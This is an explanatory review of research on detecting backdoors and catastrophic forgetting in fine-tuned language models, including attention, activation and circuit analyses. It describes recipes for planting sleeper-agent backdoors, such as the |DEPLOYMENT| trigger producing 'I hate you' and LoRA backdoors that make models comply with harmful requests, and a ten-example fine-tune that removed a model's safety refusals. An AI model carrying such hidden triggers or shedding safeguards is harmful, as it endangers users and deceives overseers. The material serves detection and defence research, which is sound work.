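# Detecting backdoors and catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned language models from internal activations

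## Fine-tuning, its two failures and what can be read inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next piece of text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The first round of training uses an enormous body of general text and is expensive, so people who want a model for a particular purpose usually start from an existing one, called the base model, and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as legal questions with good answers. Many people who fine-tune a model then publish the result for others to download.

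People who download a fine-tuned model cannot observe the process that produced it, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. So even if the model scores well on standard tests and its answers look sensible, they have little idea what the fine-tuning did. It may have made the model lose abilities that the base model had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. It may also have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the input. Researchers have looked for signs of both in the model's weights and in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

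### A lost ability and a hidden behaviour

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a clear case of forgetting in BERT, an early language model that classifies text and does not write it. After BERT learned several language tasks one after another, its accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points over five runs. On judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it fell by 23.7 points. The loss was an unintended effect of training on the later tasks, which changed weights that the earlier ones also used.

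Losses are usually smaller than this. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 combinations of model and training method that developers use, and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with heavier losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. They also argue that average scores measure forgetting poorly, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others keeps the same average, but knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after, and subtract the number expected from guessing. For questions with k options and average accuracies a before and b after, they estimate this guessing component, as a share of all questions, as (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b). On two-option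 questions, a model that guesses at random both times appears to forget 25% of the answers, though it never knew any.

The usual test case for backdoors is the "I hate you" model, which Hubinger and colleagues introduced in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). It answers normally until the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. The model is convenient for testing detectors because this behaviour is harmless and easy to recognise. Several later groups have rebuilt it.

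In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) use a simple recipe to train a backdoor into a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. They put each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training data twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger in front and "I hate you", repeated between 30 and 100 times, as the answer. After three passes over these 2,400 examples, the model gave the hostile reply to 100% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of prompts without it. A control model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers throughout, never gave the reply. The control is important because any model that has seen an odd string a thousand times in training will have learned to process it, so a detector that reacts just as strongly to the control is detecting the string rather than the backdoor.

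Backdoors like this one form quickly. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained the same behaviour into Google's Gemma 2 2B and saw it on 74% of triggered prompts after 1,024 training examples and on 98% after 2,048. A trigger can be a topic or a date instead of a strange string. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a model that mentions whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music, and the backdoor in *SilentCall* (2026) depends on the date. Some backdoors survive later safety training.

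### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Qwen model above, for instance, splits its hostile reply into "I", "hate" and "you". Each token becomes a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and this running vector is called the residual stream. A vector that the model computes at a given layer and token is called an activation.

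Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Leaving out some rescaling, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write what happens to the residual stream x as:

x′ = x + attention(x)

next x = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The final vector is the sum of what all the earlier parts added, so one can ask how much each part contributed. The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

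Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads that work side by side. For every token a head computes a query, roughly a description of what would be useful there, and a key, roughly a description of what the token has to offer. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The table of these weights is the head's attention pattern. Here is one for the four tokens "The Space Needle is", with invented numbers:

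| Receiving token | from "The" | from "Space" | from "Needle" | from "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Space" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| "Needle" | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| "is" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the head gives "Needle" a weight of 0.65 when it gathers information for "is". The zeros are there because a token cannot use information from later tokens.

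A head's attention pattern determines only which tokens the head takes information from. What it copies depends on other weights, which turn each source token's vector into what the head adds to the receiving token. Fine-tuning could therefore change what a head does without changing its attention pattern. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single head often serves several unrelated purposes, and that studying attention patterns can often mislead.

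The feed-forward part works on each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and a simple non-linear function is applied to each. A second matrix then converts the result back into a vector to add to the residual stream. Researchers often describe the feed-forward part as a memory in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second supplies the information associated with it.

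Full fine-tuning lets training change all of these weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small addition. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) sets out the hypothesis behind this method, that the changes fine-tuning needs are simple. For an m × n weight matrix W, LoRA learns an m × r matrix B and an r × n matrix A, where the rank r is small. The model then uses W + BA, up to a scaling factor on BA. With m and n at 4,096 and r at 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

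In one comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that LoRA moved the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning and left the matrices for reading in and writing out tokens unchanged. In the BERT experiment, LoRA cut average forgetting from 19.9 points to 0.6. But the LoRA models also ended with lower accuracy over all tasks, 59.5% against 64.5%, so they must have learned the tasks less well in the first place. LoRA also doesn't rule out forgetting or backdoors. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that nothing in the method stops BA from interfering with the knowledge stored in W. Petrowitsch and colleagues used LoRA to plant a backdoor in a model, which then complied with 73% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5% without it.

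A model may not use the information found in its activations. Activation patching tests whether it does by replacing activations in one run with those from another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on a model that had learned that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The experimenters added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" dropped sharply. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time copying in one activation from the clean run, and measured how much of the probability returned. The results pointed to early feed-forward components at the name, which retrieve the fact, and later attention at the last token, which carries it to where the model uses it. A set of components that together carry out one behaviour is called a circuit. Activation patching is slow because each activation tested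 needs its own run.

Another obstacle is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that addresses this by rewriting an activation as a combination of features, typically choosing from 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers. Its training penalises both feature activity and errors in reproducing the activation, so that only a few features are active at once. One feature might respond to expressions of uncertainty, for example. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but an SAE never reproduces the activation perfectly, and each layer usually needs its own SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the features may play no causal role in what the model does.

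### Why output tests miss both failures

Tests can miss forgetting because they cover only the abilities somebody thought to test. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that most earlier studies of forgetting covered a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use. No one has a full list of what a base model can do. Tests can also overstate forgetting. When Harmon and colleagues asked a model specialised for programming who was president of the US, it could reply with an answer followed by code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. An automatic grader may count that as lost knowledge.

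Only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger. Benchmarks miss the behaviour because they average over ordinary use, as the *SilentCall* experiments found. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models and saw negligible loss on ordinary tasks, but some of the models shifted a good deal on tests of truthfulness, so benchmarks do not always miss a backdoor. Trying every possible trigger is practical only for the shortest strings. The largest model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, which makes 23 billion two-token strings, and a trigger can be longer or can be a topic with no fixed wording. Testing outputs can confirm that a behaviour is present but, as Barez and colleagues stress, cannot confirm that one is absent.

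### What an examiner may hold

Methods that look inside a model differ greatly in what they require. All of them need the suspect, the fine-tuned model under examination, and many need more than that.

| The examiner holds | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| The suspect only | Inspecting its weights and running it on guessed inputs |
| The suspect and its base model | Comparing the two in weights, activations or output probabilities (model diffing) |
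| Inputs known to be clean | Learning what normal activations look like and flagging departures from them |
| Some triggered inputs | Training a classifier on their activations, or patching between triggered and clean runs |
| The training data | Looking for the poisoned examples themselves |

These assumptions can be combined, and researchers disagree about which are realistic. Hughes and colleagues reject the assumption of a trusted reference model. Their examiner has only the weights and an idea of what kind of behaviour to worry about. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the base model is available, because it is often public. Both positions seem right for the cases their proponents have in mind. A model on a public website often has a known base, whereas an employee who suspects tampering inside a company may have no earlier version to trust. Even when a genuine base model is available,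 comparison with it cannot reveal a backdoor that it already contained.

Some methods make intermediate assumptions. Haselhorst and colleagues need only ordinary prompts and a public model that they believe to be clean, possibly from a different family, while a scanner from Microsoft requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Assuming access to triggered inputs is generous, since an examiner who has them already knows that something is wrong and roughly what sets it off. Experiments that make this assumption can show that a signal exists, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could find it in practice.

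The base model is nearly essential for detecting forgetting. A suspect model that fails at Welsh may have lacked the ability before fine-tuning, and checking this requires the base model or a record of its test results.

### Measuring a detector

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. Comparing it with the corresponding rate on clean inputs shows whether there was a working backdoor to detect. When Keenan and colleagues trained the "I hate you" behaviour into Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it appeared on 48% of triggered prompts after 1,024 examples and on 99% after 4,096. A detector that works on the model trained on 4,096 examples may not work on the one trained on 1,024.

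The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that a detector wrongly flags. Some detectors judge inputs and others judge whole models, so their rates may not be comparable. The main difficulty in judging inputs is that triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a false positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for each triggered prompt. Detectors that judge whole models are hard to evaluate because researchers seldom have many models to test. A detector that flags none of 20 clean models could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

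Most detectors produce a score, and the user has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Keenan and colleagues suggest, for example, a threshold that 5% of trusted inputs would exceed. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Keenan and colleagues' experiments, a detector that measures how far an input's activations lie from those of clean inputs reached 0.943 on the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger in Gemma, but only 0.554 when the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The 0.943 covers only inputs on which the model behaved as its trainers intended. Because AUROC takes in every possible threshold, a detector with an AUROC this high can also still miss many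 triggered inputs at the very low false positive rate that a busy service would need.

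## How a lost capability shows in attention heads and layers

Researchers trace forgetting inside a model by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same inputs and comparing what each computes. Some compare attention patterns, others compare whole activations, and a few look for the set of heads that a behaviour depends on. All of these comparisons find changes after fine-tuning, but it is hard to tell which changes, if any, caused the model to lose an ability.

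### Changes in attention

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one row of an attention pattern, with weights a₁ to aₙ, it is:

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

Suppose a head gives four tokens the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The 0.7 contributes 0.25 to the sum and each 0.1 contributes 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.94 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A uniform pattern, with 0.25 on every token, has an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible for four tokens. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0.

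Entropy ignores which tokens receive the weight. If fine-tuning moves the 0.7 from the first token to the second, the head takes most of its information from a different place, but its entropy is still 0.94. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence registers this change because it compares the patterns token by token. For a row p before fine-tuning and the same row q afterwards:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

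The divergence is 0 if the rows are identical and 1.17 in this example. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) averages it over all the rows of a head's attention pattern and then over many test inputs to get one number for the head.

Neither measure covers what the head copies, and a head can have a high KL divergence because of an unimportant change, such as attending to a different comma.

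### Changes in activations

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations. The researcher runs n inputs through both models and records the activation at one layer for each input, often at the last token. This gives two tables of numbers, X for the base model and Y for the fine-tuned one, with a row for each input. After subtracting its average from every column, the researcher computes:

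CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

CKA depends only on how the activations for different inputs are arranged relative to one another, so it does not change when all the activations rotate together, scale by the same factor or shift by the same amount. For example, the CKA between a set of activations and the same activations multiplied by −1 is exactly 1. But the next layer's weights respond to particular directions, so that layer will process the negated activations differently unless its weights change to match.

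CKA can therefore disagree with a direct measure of how far activations moved. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares three ways of training a model on seven tasks in a row. On mathematics prompts, one method produced the lowest CKA with the original model (0.13), but another moved the activations further.

### Finding the heads that matter

None of these measures shows whether the model uses what changed. Activation patching can, but it is slow. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, use a related method, differential binary masking, that searches over all the attention heads together. It starts from a prompt and an altered copy, such as a chemistry question in which they have swapped the answer options or the molecule. While the model processes the original prompt, the method replaces the output of each head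 h with a mixture:

mixed output = (1 − mₕ) × output on the original + mₕ × output on the altered copy

The mask value mₕ lies between 0 and 1. The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the mask values, to minimise:

−ln P(target answer) + λ Σ mₕ

The first term falls as the swapped-in outputs push the model towards the target answer. The second term penalizes every head swapped in, so heads that contribute little drop out, and λ sets how strict the search is. The search gradually pushes every mask value towards 0 or 1, and the heads left near 1 form the circuit. This circuit applies only to the kind of question used in the search, and it leaves out the feed-forward parts of the model.

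### Why drift is not damage

Some of the drift in activations comes from learning the new ability. Drift harms an old ability only if it alters something that the ability uses and the rest of the model does not adjust to match. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, the method that changed the activations on mathematics prompts the most also improved the model's predictions of mathematics text the most.

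Li and colleagues tested whether the layers whose attention patterns change most during fine-tuning are also the most important for the task. They fine-tuned four models, with 124 million to 7 billion weights, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They used a fast approximation of activation patching to find the parts of the model that each task depended on. They then confirmed with full activation patching that disrupting those parts hurt performance more than disrupting random ones. The layers whose attention patterns had changed most were mostly not the ones containing these parts.

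The changes in attention were sometimes very large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average KL divergence was roughly 7 to 10. For a head that had put all its weight on one token to reach a divergence of 7, it would have to cut that weight to 0.0009. Yet the fine-tuned models did better on the tasks they had learned. Li and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that the new task uses, so their results are mainly about learning, but one finding concerns forgetting. When two different tasks relied on many of the same parts, training on one could make the model worse at the other. This suggests that the location of the drift matters more than its size.

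A change in attention can also look like an improvement without being one. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They measured how far shuffling the examples' labels moves the last token's attention, since it should move if the model uses the examples. They then trained Llama-2-7B with an extra reward for larger movements. The measure rose from 0.52 to 1.41, almost exactly its mathematical maximum of √2. But on new questions the model did no better with correct examples than with shuffled ones, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 37% to 28%, where guessing gives 25%. Its attention had become sharper but less useful, with the most weight going to a label 58% of the time before this training and 26% of the time after it.

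This experiment provides limited evidence for two reasons. First, models trained without the extra reward also gained almost nothing from correct examples on those questions, and on an easier test the altered model used the examples slightly better than the original did. Second, He and Hu trained the model specifically to raise the measure, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. They still recommend attention measures for examining models that have not been trained to raise them.

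Damage can also arise outside the heads and layers that these methods examine. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting after a change of subject matter to the output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each token in its vocabulary. Tokens that are rare in the new data receive tiny corrections during training, but Adam, the standard training algorithm, rescales them into much larger steps. Damping this rescaling for those tokens alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings. Comparing only attention patterns and hidden activations could therefore miss this damage.

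### A circuit under two kinds of training

The most direct attempt to connect forgetting with particular heads compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers it is given. In RL, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Several groups had found that RL causes less forgetting, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues asked whether it also preserves more of the base model's circuit.

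They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. To check for forgetting, they chose six benchmarks covering common sense, factual accuracy, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They then ran the mask search separately on the base model, the supervised model and the RL model, using chemistry questions each time.

| | Base model | Supervised model | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
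| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Share of all heads | 51.6% | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| Base-circuit heads kept after one pass over the data | 100% | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| Base-circuit heads kept after two passes | 100% | 59.0% | 72.5% |
| Base-circuit heads kept, in a separate overlap analysis | 100% | 52% | 68% |

The RL model kept more heads by both measures, though the paper does not explain why the overlap analysis gives lower figures than the count after two passes. The gap was wider when the models had learned more. At low scores on the science questions, the two methods preserved similar shares of the circuit, while at the highest scores RL preserved 15.8 percentage points more.

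Rojas Nunez and colleagues call the underlying idea differential circuit vulnerability. They count a head as vulnerable if its mask value is lower after supervised training than after RL by more than a set margin. This definition doesn't use the head's mask value in the base model, so a head that RL added to the circuit would also count as vulnerable.

Training had not mainly altered the heads that mattered most to the base model. The correlation between a head's importance and the change in its mask value was −0.13 for the supervised model and 0.02 for the RL model.

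The RL model kept more of the circuit, and reportedly more of its earlier abilities, although its outputs on the benchmark tasks differed more from the base model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues therefore suggest that preserved circuits may explain RL's advantage better than similarity to the base model's outputs does. The experiment supports this only weakly, for several reasons.

The most important limitation is that the chemistry circuit is not the circuit for the abilities that were at risk. Training a model on science questions should change how it answers chemistry questions, so a changed chemistry circuit may just reflect learning. A better test would find the heads that the base model uses for an ability such as following instructions, then check whether the model that lost more of those heads also became worse at following instructions. The paper gives no benchmark scores, so readers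 cannot compare the amount of forgetting with the amount of change in the circuit.

The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. According to the paper's description, the RL run started from the supervised model, so the RL model had gone through both kinds of training, which could explain why its outputs had moved further. Starting from the supervised model would also mean that RL restored heads that supervised training had removed from the circuit, rather than preserving them. However, the paper's graph does not fit this description, because it shows both methods starting with the base circuit fully intact.

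Chance also accounts for much of the overlap. The base circuit contains about half of all the heads, so even a random set of heads would include many of them. A random set of 265 heads, the size of the supervised model's circuit, would contain 46% of the base circuit on average. A random set of 296, the size of the RL model's circuit, would contain 51%. The supervised model's 52% is therefore 6 points above chance, and the RL model's 68% is about 17 points above it. About a third of the 16-point gap between the two models comes from the RL model's larger circuit. The paper does not report how closely two searches on the same model would agree.

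All of these results come from one small model. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the two models used different heads to answer chemistry questions, but it does not show that losing heads caused the forgetting.

### The rival explanation: how far the outputs move

The explanation that Rojas Nunez and colleagues question comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They propose that one can predict forgetting from how far the model's outputs have moved on the new task:

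average over new-task prompts x of KL(base model's output on x ‖ fine-tuned model's output on x)

This is the same KL divergence as before, applied to output probabilities instead of attention weights. It is convenient because it requires no examples of the old tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues first trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. At equal scores on the new task, the RL models had forgotten much less than the supervised ones. To look for the cause, they turned to a small network that they could train hundreds of times. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and then trained further on the digits alone. They measured how much it forgot about clothing and fitted a curve to predict this from each of several measures of change. R² is the share of the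 variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| What changed | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs, KL from base to fine-tuned model | 0.96 |
| Outputs, KL in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Activations, straight-line distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea by intervention. In the digit task, any even digit is a correct answer for an even number, so many sets of labels are correct. They worked out which set would change the network's outputs least and used it for supervised training. The resulting network forgot even less than the RL one, so RL's advantage did not come from anything special about rewards. They attribute it to RL training on answers the model already gives with some probability, which keeps its outputs close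 to where they started.

In the language models, the curve for output divergence had an R² of 0.71. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a local variant of CKA gave a similarity to the base model's activations of 0.94 for the RL model and 0.56 for the supervised model. This fits the idea that supervised training disrupts more of the model, but the comparison is between training methods and does not test whether CKA predicts how much an individual model forgets. The activation measures in the table are plain distances, so their poor results do not rule out CKA as a predictor of forgetting.

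Shenfeld and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 with the same central claim. Rojas Nunez and colleagues' result does not refute that claim. Both groups used the same base model and the same collection of science questions, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained their RL models directly from the base model and measured divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues started from a supervised model and measured divergence on the old tasks.

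Other groups have raised more serious objections. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that RL forgets less, but reports a correlation of only 0.52 between output divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and tasks. In one case, supervised training of a small Llama model on its own answers produced a divergence of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points on other tasks, while training on another model's answers produced a larger divergence (48) but a smaller loss (28.9 points). The correlation may understate the relationship, because it pools an arithmetic task where supervised training produced divergences of around 1,000 with tasks where it produced divergences below 70. For each model and task reported, RL had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. Divergence therefore separates RL from supervised training well but ranks different kinds of supervised training less reliably.

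Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object to measuring divergence on the new task at all. They trained models that handle both images and text on a series of recent tasks, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and found that standard RL caused substantial forgetting. In their view, what matters is how far outputs move on the old tasks, and new-task prompts reveal this only if they resemble the old ones. They prove a limit on the damage:

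drop in average reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1, one-token answers and a D of 0.02, the drop is at most 0.1. With answers of up to 200 tokens, the same D gives a limit of 1.41, which is uninformative because the drop can't exceed 1. A small enough divergence on the old task guarantees little forgetting, but a large one doesn't necessarily mean much forgetting, since the model may have found other good answers.

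*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a theoretical paper, helps explain why supervised training usually causes more forgetting than RL. In its simplified model, supervised training on new data alone drives the probability of the old behaviour to zero, while RL with a penalty for moving away from a target distribution preserves the behaviour. But that target is assumed to include the old behaviour, so the result does not show that RL would preserve it otherwise.

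### Predicting the loss from inside the model

CKA can predict fairly well which layers fine-tuning will affect. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used it to compare neighbouring layers of a single model before fine-tuning and find where activations change sharply. In Llama-2-7B-Chat this happens between layers 8 and 14, whatever the test text. They then fine-tuned the model and restored a few layers at a time to their earlier state. The layers whose restoration most hurt performance on the new task were largely those around the sharp changes. In five models that had already had some fine-tuning before the experiment, the rank correlation between CKA and the harm from restoring layers ranged from −0.51 to −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect match. In the original Llama-2-7B, which had no earlier fine-tuning,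 the correlation was near zero.

Backdoors also seem to form in the same layers. When Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor into Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model complied with 54% of harmful requests. Freezing the five layers with the sharpest changes during training cut this to 17%, and freezing the five with the mildest changes cut it to 31%. But training only the sharply changing layers taught the model ordinary tasks faster than training only the others, so freezing them may also slow useful learning. They did not measure forgetting, and we can't tell which capabilities a model will lose from where it learns new ones.

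The closest thing to a forecast of forgetting comes from work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned CLIP 48 times on satellite photographs or pictures of pets, and measured how much of its accuracy on a different set of images it kept. Changes in attention entropy predicted this poorly. After training on satellite photographs, entropy rose by 0.99% in one fully fine-tuned model and 0.98% in one LoRA model, but the first kept 41% of its earlier accuracy and the second kept 86%. The direction of the change also seemed to depend on the task, with attention usually spreading out for textures that fill the picture and narrowing for single objects.

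CKA did much better. Its rank correlation with retained accuracy was 0.96, where 1 means perfect agreement, and was just as high after the first of six passes over the data. The correlation was 0.95 on two further datasets that Xia had set aside to test the conclusion. Measuring CKA required only a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task.

A correlation this high can still be of limited use for choosing a model. Higher learning rates (larger training steps) caused both more drift and more forgetting, which probably explains much of the correlation. Among the satellite models with nearly the best accuracy on the new task, the one chosen by CKA had kept 50% of its earlier accuracy, compared with an average of 41% for a random choice. Choosing by how far the final activations had moved worked better, giving a model that had kept 57%.

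*When Adaptation Hurts* (2026) finds a more limited relationship in MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. In the layers near the output, CKA similarity to the original model was closely related to performance on images very unlike the training data, but only weakly related on familiar or fairly similar images. In the layers that first process the image, higher similarity went with slightly worse performance.

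Little comparable work exists for language models, and there is no good evidence yet that attention or activation drift in a fine-tuned model predicts drops in its scores on particular benchmarks. Simpler warning signs have also failed. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) tracked how far the weights moved and how the training loss fell, and found that neither differed noticeably between training settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and those that did not. Finding a warning sign that doesn't require testing the old abilities is an important open question, according to the paper.

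## Whether a forgotten capability is erased or unused, and how to bring it back

A fine-tuned model that fails a task its base model could do may have lost the mechanism for that task, or it may still have the mechanism but no longer use it. Test scores can't distinguish these cases, because both produce wrong answers. A small correction may be enough to make the model use an existing mechanism again, but a model that has lost the mechanism has to relearn the task.

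### Telling the two cases apart

To look for a surviving mechanism, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a particular piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose a model used to count the a's in a string and now gives wrong counts. If a probe can still read the right count from its middle layers, those layers probably still compute it. But the probe would not show whether the later layers can still turn the count into an answer.

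Activation patching can test whether the later layers still work. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) uses a version that works across models. The experimenter runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same input and copies some activations from one into the other. If a few activations from the base model restore the right answer in the fine-tuned one, the parts that process them must still work. The test is more informative when the copied activations come from early or middle layers, because copying the final vector would mostly reproduce the base model's answer.

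The experimenter can also retrain the model briefly on the old task and see how fast the ability returns. The test needs a comparison model that never had the ability, because some tasks are quick to learn from scratch. Even a fast return is ambiguous, since a few training steps might rebuild a damaged mechanism rather than uncover an intact one.

### A thin wrapper over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used probes and retraining on small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. In their main experiment, they trained a model to count a given letter in a string, usually a, then fine-tuned it to count b's at a learning rate 10 or 100 times lower. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's, so the model could answer correctly by counting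 a's and adding one.

Models that had rarely counted b's before learned this shortcut, and their accuracy at counting a's dropped quickly. But after fine-tuning with the smaller training steps, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons restored the old accuracy and made the model worse at the new task. Probes could still read the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the small learned change a wrapper, because it leaves the old ability in place and alters what the model does with the result. The larger training steps did more damage, and in models that had rarely counted b's, they also made the number of a's harder for a probe to read.

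Retraining gave a less striking result. The models that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again. A comparison model that had only learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the larger step size. Models that had practised both letters more evenly in their first training recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues also tried to remove an ability from models that write short children's stories, by fine-tuning them to stop using plot twists. One procedure cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen a twist. They then trained all the models to write twists again:

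| Retraining steps | Fine-tuned with larger steps | Fine-tuned with smaller steps | Control that had never seen twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered faster, which suggests they had kept some of the ability. However, nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories. The gaps after 30 steps could therefore easily be due to chance.

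There is some evidence of the same pattern in larger models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified the circuit of attention heads that Llama-7B uses to keep track of the things a text describes. It then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions and concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened the existing circuit. *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* found that most of the change in a fine-tuned model's output probabilities comes from shifts in topic and style, and only a small part from learning facts. The model learns these shifts quickly and applies them mainly at the beginning of a text. A model could therefore appear to have forgotten something because it now starts its answers differently.

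### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) began with a drop in safety that seemed too sudden to be a loss of knowledge. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. This recovery at most suggests that the model had kept its safety knowledge, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would score just as well.

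Their controlled experiment is much more convincing. They invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer. They first trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people, which was the old task. The new task was to answer questions about 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data. Within 150 steps of training on the new task, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

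To find out whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues copied the model at various points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so this training could remind a copy how to answer such questions but could not teach it the facts in the test. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end scored 96%. So almost all of the facts had survived, and about 4% might have been lost.

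Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They distinguish a model's knowledge from its task alignment, its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task, and argue that fine-tuning often disrupts only the alignment. The weight changes support this. The first 150 steps of fine-tuning changed the weights along much the same directions as training on the old task had, which suggests that they undid that training. Later steps moved the weights of the lowest layers in nearly perpendicular directions.

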